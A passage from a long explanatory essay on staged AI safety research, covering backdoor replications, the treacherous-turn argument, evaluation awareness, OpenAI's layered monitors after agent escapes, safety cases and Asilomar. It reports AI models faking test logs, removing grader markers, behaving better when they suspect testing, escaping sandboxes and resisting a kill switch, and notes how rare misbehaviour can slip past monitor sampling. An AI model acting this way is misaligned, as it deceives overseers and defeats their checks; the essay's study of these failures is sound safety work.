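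Other attempts had different results. A blogger's small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors could be added to small models and removed almost instantly. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoors that disappeared after further training on harmless data. These experiments show that a finding about one model organism may depend on details that nobody thought important, such as the algorithm that adjusts the network. They don't refute the 2024 result, because they used different models, triggers and training methods.

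A clean test also doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. When the replicators trained their pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs with the other method, it disappeared and came back during the same safety training, so a developer who tested while it was absent would have wrongly reported that the training had removed it.

### Extrapolating from small models

Developers who test at several sizes still have to extend the trend to a size they haven't built. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a mathematical reason to expect them to guess too low. Suppose that the effort needed to keep a model safe has two parts, one that grows slowly with capability and one that starts tiny but grows fast:

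effort = 10 × *N*^0.5 + 0.01 × *N*^1.5

A trend can look steady at every stage and still predict the next one badly. In this invented example, the effort is about 10 at *N* = 1 and 110 at *N* = 100. A developer who expects another elevenfold rise by *N* = 10,000 will budget for about 1,200. The true figure is 11,000, because by then the second part makes up most of the effort. Canale proves that fits on small models underestimate the effort whenever it is a sum of such terms, but doesn't claim that today's frontier models follow this pattern.

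In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception, became noticeably more common. They then tried to predict the results for the five most capable models using the other 12. Their best method had an AI system read the training data and judge how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour, then combined that judgement with figures such as how often each fault had appeared in the weaker models.

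This method scored 0.80 on AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that went wrong than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The method did better than leading AI models that simply made a forecast, even when they could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. For this kind of fault, reading the data was more useful than looking up the results of the previous stage. The method still used weaker models to learn how common each fault was.

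A score of 0.80 is encouraging for a new technique but far too low to rely on when deciding whether research should move to the next stage. When Chen and colleagues drew a balanced sample of cases, the method classified about 70 per cent correctly. They measured the faults with multiple-choice questions and used only 1,000 training examples at a time, so the result may not extend to the long reinforcement learning runs that produce frontier models.

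### The treacherous turn

All of these experiments treat a model as something that behaves in the same way whether or not it benefits from the outcome of the test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an advanced system might have an interest in the result. His argument for what he named the treacherous turn has five steps:

1. The system has goals that conflict with what its developers want.
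2. It understands that they are watching, and that they will change it or shut it down if they discover this.
3. While it is weak, it achieves more of its goals by cooperating than by resisting.
4. It is able to behave well in whatever tests they give it.
5. Later it becomes strong enough to get more by force than by cooperation, and it stops cooperating.

If the first four hold, developers would see good behaviour in the early stages from both a safe system and a dangerous one. *Treacherous Turn*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the threshold at which a system can take what it wants from the threshold at which it can resist being switched off or altered. Both matter for the last step. They might be far apart, and developers can no longer correct a system that has crossed only the second.

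Bostrom also explained why a run of successes makes people less cautious. Making a weak system more intelligent usually makes it safer, as when a better driving program has fewer crashes. After years of this, anyone who expects the pattern to change looks like an alarmist whose predictions keep failing.

The turn can happen without a long-term plot. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being helpful, so it is helpful and everyone is pleased. Once it is clever enough, it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early record was misleading even though the system was never pretending.

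The argument shows that such a system would be hard to detect, but not how likely anyone is to build one. The first step is an assumption about motives and the fourth needs considerable skill, so people who accept the logic can reasonably disagree about the probability.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 800 of 1,000 systems are safe and 200 are not, but nobody can tell which. A safe system passes a given test 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect on the evidence by comparing a test that most unsafe systems fail with one that nearly all of them pass.

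| | Unsafe systems pass 20% of the time | Unsafe systems pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 792 | 792 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 40 | 190 |
| Chance that a system which passed is unsafe | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| Chance that a system which failed is unsafe | 95% | 56% |

Before the test, the chance that a given system was unsafe was 20 per cent. A pass on the first test cuts that to less than 5 per cent. A pass on the second leaves it almost unchanged. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a system is safe by a ratio:

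odds after = odds before × (chance that a safe system passes ÷ chance that an unsafe system passes)

The odds start at 4 to 1. The first test multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or nearly five, and the second by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04.

More tests help less than one might expect, because their results aren't independent. A system that can see through one test can probably see through the others. If the results were independent, passing ten tests of the second kind would lower the chance that a system is unsafe to about 14 per cent. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 unsafe systems will eventually fail a test, while the other 50 always pass. After enough tests, 850 systems remain and 50 of them, or 5.9 per cent, are unsafe. Further tests of the same sort won't reduce that figure.

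Even on the poor test, a failure raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 20 to 56 per cent. Developers can therefore learn much more from a small failure, such as the escapes at OpenAI in May 2026, than from a long run of passes.

### When there is no second try

The alignment researcher John Wentworth generalised the problem in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth reasoned that if this process works for AI, people will probably solve the problems that way, so catastrophes will mostly happen in worlds where this process fails. He therefore wanted safety researchers to concentrate on those worlds.

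Tests on one system would fail to predict the next if capability jumped suddenly or a system were deceptive, but also if people simply didn't know what to ask. In one hypothetical example, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works perfectly and spreads around the world, but it can easily be turned into a bomb, a risk nobody thought to ask about. The AI told no lies, and every test of the generator succeeded. More stages would have helped only if somebody at one of them had asked whether the design could be turned into a weapon.

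In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive test can happen only once. Engineers must develop their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on the first system that could. That test takes place under new conditions, however many trials came before, and if it fails, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but usually can't reach if something breaks after launch.

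OpenAI has taken nearly the opposite view. In a 2025 statement, it described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and argued that in that case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who examines the statement in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported releasing models step by step at the time but thought OpenAI relied too much on progress being smooth. He argued that new models had already brought abrupt changes, and that a future one could make existing safeguards useless just as it made their failure more dangerous. He thought working in steps was valuable only if developers used it partly to decide when to stop.

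### What can be learned beforehand

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in 2022. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Only the claim he rejected would make staged research pointless. Engineers get one launch for a space probe, but they have learned a great deal about launches from earlier rockets that blew up.

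Hubinger and colleagues had a related reply to the worry that models might already be hiding their faults. They argued that models that deceive badly will plausibly appear before models that deceive very well. To catch deception at that early stage, they recommended testing a series of models, each with slightly more effective compute than the last, including saved copies from a single training run. This is the best argument for small steps in the dispute, because a large step could skip that stage.

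Developers can lose this opportunity by training away each failure as they find it. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of safety training can fit a model to the tests that exposed its faults, and may even teach it to hide those faults. This would remove the clumsy systems in the table and leave the skilful ones. A team can guard against this by reserving some tests for checking the result and never using them in training.

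A second reply is that concealment takes abilities which developers can measure. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They wrote five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of whether it understands and can use facts about its own situation. None of the frontier models they tested reached a worrying level. They argued that a model which fails such tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. Their argument challenges the fourth step of Bostrom's without requiring any knowledge of the system's motives. But it holds only until models pass the tests, and the results describe the models of early 2025.

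Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the sleeper agents. The probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, which is close to perfect, but the researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. To help predict the behaviour of the next system, internal findings also have to transfer between models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes attempts to use the working parts of one model to locate the equivalent parts of another. The method worked best between models of similar size, and transfer was often harder from small models to large ones, the direction staged research needs, than from large to small.

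Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another source of evidence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may omit, shape or hide this reasoning. The reasoning is worth reading while it remains informative, but a decision to move to the next stage shouldn't depend on it alone.

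### Models that recognise a test

In the second step of Bostrom's argument, the system understands that people are watching. Researchers can partly measure this as evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, while a group of people scored 0.92. Both found it easier to recognise tests of agents than tests of ordinary conversation, which is unfortunate because agents can do the most damage.

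Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) covers whether the model notices a test unprompted, which is different from recognising one when asked. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model in some cases behaved worse, so its good behaviour had depended partly on thinking that somebody was checking.

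OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found the same connection in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two models to consult rules against covert action, then tested the models in 26 kinds of test. For the model o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the 0.4 per cent figure doesn't show how much.

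By 2026 the problem was interfering with the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in a preliminary assessment, but that the model very often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This was the honest response to a test of the kind in the table's right-hand column, but it left Anthropic with less outside evidence than it would have had about a weaker model.

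None of this proves that the models have hidden goals. A model may behave better in tests much as a driver slows down near a police car, without any further plan. The measurements probably also miss some awareness of being tested, since most count only what appears in a model's output.

Evaluation awareness may at least be predictable. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues used probes to measure how well the internal activity of 15 open models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, distinguished tests from real use. The distinction became clearer with model size, along a regular curve. If this holds for larger models, developers can use small ones to estimate when their behavioural tests will stop being reliable, which would give them time to make the tests more realistic or develop other kinds of evidence.

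### Consciousness

For the welfare of AI systems, researchers have no agreed test even for the system they are studying, let alone for predicting the next one. Butlin and Lappas describe the most systematic attempt so far, a list of 14 "indicators" that a large team drew from neuroscientific theories in 2023. Each indicator is a property that would make consciousness more likely. No system the team examined had more than a few indicators, but the team thought existing techniques could produce most of them. Some indicators are defined using words such as "belief" that have no agreed meaning for a machine, so two careful researchers could give the same system different scores.

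The list is also based on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If the neuroscientist Anil Seth is right that consciousness requires life, an ordinary computer could have all 14 indicators without being conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, has put the chance that successors to today's language models will be conscious within a decade at 25 per cent or more. He doesn't consider a model's own reports that it is conscious to be strong evidence.

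So nobody can fill in the table for consciousness. To judge how strongly a positive result suggests consciousness, researchers would need to know how often conscious and unconscious systems produce one, but they don't know whether any given AI system is conscious. Deliberately building a conscious system wouldn't solve this, because they couldn't confirm that they had succeeded. A team that moved from a small model to a larger one might record that the number of indicators had risen from three to six, but it couldn't say whether the risk of suffering had doubled, increased a hundredfold or stayed at zero.

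## Written records: logs, system cards and safety cases

Written records make research safer in three ways. After a failure, investigators can use them to work out what happened. Outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. And if a team writes down in advance what would make it stop, it will find a bad result harder to explain away. People can also see from a record how weak a test was, though the record can't make the test stronger.

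Different records serve different purposes. A running log, which staff or machines write during the work, is best for reconstructing a failure. Outsiders mostly depend on published reports such as system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety case explains why a team thinks it can safely go ahead. The team can write it before making the decision and include the conditions for stopping.

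### Logs kept during the work

In 2022 Meta published the logbook from the training of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Engineers took turns watching the run, which used 992 chips for about two months, and left notes for whoever came next. According to Meta's paper, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and tried something else. They once replaced the algorithm that adjusts the network with a simpler one, saw that learning had stalled, and changed back.

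A description of the finished model could easily leave out such a detour, but people who later try to explain an odd behaviour may need to know about it. This is because attempts to replicate the sleeper agents suggested that this algorithm can matter.

A log is even more useful when the system changes itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code to become a better programmer. It starts as one simple agent built around a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Scores on one such test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The researchers kept the working versions in an archive arranged as a family tree, so they could trace a change back to the agent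 that introduced it.

Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, reported that one agent claimed to have tested its code and produced a log in which every test passed, although it had never run the tests. When the researchers set the system to correct this behavior, one version earned a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented tests. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers discovered this by tracing the changes made to the code.

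An agent's own account of its work is therefore poor evidence, so the log has to come from a system that the agent can't edit. The archive was also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues admitted only agents that ran properly and could still edit code. That is sensible for developing better coding agents, but a safety investigator would also want the rejected ones, in case one of them failed in an informative way.

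### Replaying the July attack

In October 2026 OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying its logs of the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

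The monitoring has several layers, according to Diario TI. Classifiers that use little compute first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. When they flag something, a second model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the activity still looks suspicious, an investigating agent goes through the full history, and in sensitive cases an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before anyone alerts a human. OpenAI isn't yet sure that the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag.

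That random sample works well for behaviour that happens often. If the classifiers miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, the chance that at least one of *n* cases reaches the second layer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5 per cent for one case, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. The sample would almost certainly have included some of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. It would probably miss a model that misbehaved only once, even if that one act was enough to cause harm.

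The replay shows that the new monitors can recognise the attack that prompted OpenAI to expand them, which is a minimum requirement. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A fairer trial would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen. It would also include a large amount of ordinary work, because replaying one attack can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. If they flagged one in a thousand harmless tasks and the company ran a million such tasks a day, staff would have to deal with a thousand false alerts daily.

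OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A replay can measure when the alert arrives, but not how people would have responded. The September escape is better evidence because people responded to an actual alert. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later.

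### From model cards to system cards

Outsiders rarely see the logs and usually get a report instead. The modern form of this report goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues published in 2019. They wanted each model to come with a short document stating its intended uses, the data behind it and how well it worked for different groups of people. For a program that detects smiles, for example, the document should report separate error rates for older and younger women and men.

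As models became general assistants, developers began to write system cards, which cover the filters and other safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. System cards are much longer than the model cards proposed in 2019 and include tests for dangerous abilities, but they don't always include what that proposal asked for. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card in 2023, but in its technical report it withheld the model's size, the computation used to train it and how the training data was constructed.

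A long record can still contain claims that outsiders can't check. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. OpenAI hopes the figures will help companies agree on a common measure of progress, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code, so third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

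An outsider who can examine the underlying records is in a better position. Apollo Research, one of the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, is to have six people working inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
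- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, the company would be able to tell.

Apollo will receive saved copies of models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of changes to training. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not remove something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

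These terms are reasonable for a company with secrets, some of which would be dangerous to publish, but they give OpenAI some control over the public version. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### What the law now requires

Until recently, a developer could decide for itself whether and when to publish. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, promised that the company would publish its findings with each frontier release. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making an experimental version available.

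California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to issue a report by the day they release a new frontier model. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may cut trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but must explain the cuts and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models.

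The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the market. They have to justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's main document under both sets of rules. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that judgement no longer hold. For example, if a company approves a model because the model can't hide its reasoning from monitors, the approval should expire once the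 model learns to do so. A condition this specific can bind people later, unlike a general remark that circumstances may change.

Both sets of rules tie the main report to a model's release, which leaves a gap for staged research. The experimental model behind most of the July attack was never intended for release, so the rules would never have required a public report on it. California's confidential summaries of internal risks partly fill this gap, but other researchers can't learn from them.

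### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 indicators on which they publish enough information, such as the sources of their training data or how they monitor use. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happened after release.

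The fall of 18 points overstates the change in behaviour because the researchers had introduced new indicators and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The index also measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to, although IBM wasn't competing to build the most capable models. The scores predate California's law, so they can't show whether it has helped.

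### A safety case for one training run

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for each claim and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A system card, by contrast, can list a hundred test results without an explanation of what they show together. British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the method later spread to other dangerous industries. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main goal at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

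Suppose a team plans a 30-day RL run in a cluster with no internet connection. Its main claim is that the model won't damage any computer outside the cluster. A fragment of the case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | A model of similar ability has attacked every route out | 200 attempts by the latest saved copy, none successful |
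| If it gets out, staff will stop it in time | Finding and stopping it takes less time than breaking into another computer | Slowest of ten drills: 25 minutes; fastest break-in during tests: four hours |
| Both claims will hold until day 30 | The team will repeat the tests as the model improves | A new copy attacks the barriers every three days; any escape stops the run |

Writing the argument down exposes weaknesses that are hard to see from the evidence alone. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 200 attempts would all fail 82 per cent of the time. The training run might give the model 100,000 opportunities, and at that rate about a hundred would succeed. The 200 failures therefore support the first claim only weakly, and the team has to rely heavily on the second.

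The drills are weak evidence for the second claim if staff knew they were coming, and a stop order may not work when the team needs it. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that David Robinson, the former employee, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A reviewer could send the case back until the team has tried its stop order, without warning staff, on a model that resists it.

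In the third claim, the team wrote that it would stop after "any escape", so nobody can argue on day 12 that this one was minor and that the engineers have already fixed the flaw. OpenAI made roughly that argument in response to the outage on 4 July.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI adopted part of this approach in guidelines for frontier RL runs, published after its September escape. They cover technical safeguards, staff decision-making and incident investigations.

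Developers should review their training data and the programs that score the model, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They should measure how often a model recognises a test and set "blocking thresholds" for that rate, as *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports. They should use saved copies of the model in training to attack their own containment. An alert should pause the run automatically and reach someone on call.

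Two of the recommendations protect the records. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and should keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to write it while behaving as before, and investigators would lose one of their best sources.

The operational guidelines call for staff to record dissent through a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. They also require senior approval, the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version, a list of remaining risks, and incident responses scaled to severity. After an incident, the company should find the root cause and disclose it publicly.

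OpenAI acknowledged that the guidelines apply to RL training, not to internal or external deployment, and that they were early practices it had yet to turn into a formal framework. It considered full safety cases hard to achieve because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that full compliance would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but wouldn't be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing risks one by one offers little protection against those not on the list. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if the attempt fails or the model abandons it. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May support his view.

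### The danger of "paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In safety engineering, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI literature that Feakins and colleagues review is mostly about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development and would never be judged safe just because a test flight didn't crash.

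On this view, a developer worried about biological weapons should first ask whether it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. If it can't leave out all of this material, it should use later training to reduce the danger, then add further safeguards, and finally name someone who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. It should record what it tried at each step. A team that starts its safety case after training is too late to filter the training data, which is perhaps the most effective of these measures.

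Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published sketch claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Writing such documents can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving decisions already made.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety case missed dangers that a serious search would have found.

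Defenders of AI safety cases can answer part of this criticism with their own earlier work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted design, training and fine-tuning as development. Another early framework focused on deployment but noted that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but consider them too brief. OpenAI's guidelines go further, since they apply before a run continues. But a safety case that covers only RL begins after pretraining, so it can't address whether the developer should have removed something from the pretraining data.

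Defenders also have a reason to rely more on testing than aircraft engineers do. An engineer chooses the parts of an engine and can calculate how they will behave. An AI developer chooses the data and the training procedure, but nobody designs the resulting connections. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect it to be difficult to prove mathematically that such complex networks are correct. Careful decisions during development are worth recording, but they give less assurance about a model than about an engine, and developers have to state this in the safety case.

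The borrowed method is hard to apply to the worst outcomes. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle partly because multiplying probability by severity gives absurd results when the harm is the end of humanity. But if the harm is that large, hardly any precaution is disproportionate. The principle can help a team choose between two safeguards, but it gives very little guidance on whether to start the run.

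Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for facts that support that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case grows out of a continuous search for hazards, so most of the work is collecting evidence. Their reply works only if the search comes first. A team could make that more likely by paying a second group to write the case against the run.

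### A complete record, written too late

Suppose a developer decides on Monday to begin a large training run and starts it the same day. On Friday it publishes a full and accurate account of every test it carried out, including the failures. Outsiders can use the account to check the developer's claims, and investigators have everything they need to reconstruct an accident, provided the logs date from the time of the tests. But the account could not have prevented the run, because the developer published it after the run had started.

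The delay also affects how people judge the results. Suppose a safety test has five reasonable versions, and an unsafe model would pass each of them 30 per cent of the time. If the team chooses one version beforehand, the model's chance of passing stays at 30 per cent. If the team runs all five and then decides which one matters, its chance of finding at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, assuming the results are independent. A complete record lets readers see the failed versions and object, but by then the company has spent money on the run and told its investors about it.

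Medical trials provide some evidence of how much it matters to record what will be measured before seeing the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same period, so advance declaration may not explain the whole difference.

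A person who has to finish a safety report by launch day can describe the risks accurately and still have no influence on the launch. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he left the company in 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, and thinks it rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care.

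Test results can change a release decision if they are available before it is made. OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions, and cancelled the release. If OpenAI had instead published the same findings in a system card a week after launch, customers would have learned of the problems when they already had the model.

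Developers could write much of the record in advance with little effort. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies disclose, publicly or to trusted partners, the expected dates of a run, the compute and data they will use, the capability they expect and how they will watch for danger. They could also state which results would make them stop. A company that wants to keep these conditions secret could give them to an outside assessor or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Once the company released the document, anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the conditions had not changed.

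A late record is still useful for the next decision. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack came out six weeks after the breach, too late to help Hugging Face, but it includes a chronology, lessons for security and alignment, and a plan of action. Before approving another run, reviewers can check whether the company has followed that plan.

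## Open discussion before dangerous experiments in biology

Researchers can also describe a plan to colleagues and hear their objections before acting on it. Biologists have more than fifty years' experience of this, which is the longest test of the premise that discussion corrects errors without spreading dangerous knowledge.

### An objection to Paul Berg's plan

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described an experiment she hoped to do. She worked for the biochemist Paul Berg, whose team was learning to join DNA from different species and wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli* bacteria. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at the laboratory, objected that the altered bacteria might escape, infect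 people and give them cancer.

Berg consulted other colleagues and couldn't rule this out. His team went on joining DNA in test tubes but put off inserting it into bacteria, the step that worried his colleagues. In 1972 Mertz helped to discover a much easier way of joining DNA, but she too held off from growing the product. Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues showed in 1973 that joined DNA copies itself inside bacteria. The patent on the process named only Boyer and Cohen as inventors and earned more than $250 million. Researchers who wait for their colleagues' approval can lose a great deal to others who see less reason to wait.

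By then many laboratories could do such experiments, so a private understanding was no longer enough. Scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and it appointed a committee led by Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have broken the pause.

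### Containment matched to risk

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide how the work could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out what they agreed. Researchers should design containment into every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference described four levels:

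| Containment | Intended for experiments in which |
|---|---|
| Minimal | scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small |
| Low | the organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will be no more harmful or harder to treat |
| Moderate | the organism might well cause disease or ecological damage |
| High | the disease or ecological damage could be severe |

The participants at Asilomar also agreed that a few experiments should not go ahead at all, because no barrier available at the time could contain them. These included copying the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens.

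Besides sealed cabinets and filtered air, the participants wanted biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) included both kinds of barrier in its guidelines of June 1976. One grade of biological containment required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to pass on the inserted DNA under natural conditions. If someone spilled a billion such bacteria, at most ten could pass it on. If cabinets and filters let out only one bacterium in a thousand, the expected number of those outside the building would be at most 0.01. This calculation is valid only if the two barriers fail independently. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that lacks the skills to do harm even if it escapes its sandbox.

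NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence came in, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from the stricter requirements. Specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and a report published in March 1978 judged the danger to the general public to be of no practical consequence. Government scientists also tested the original worry in a high-containment laboratory, using a mouse virus, and found that its DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was on its own.

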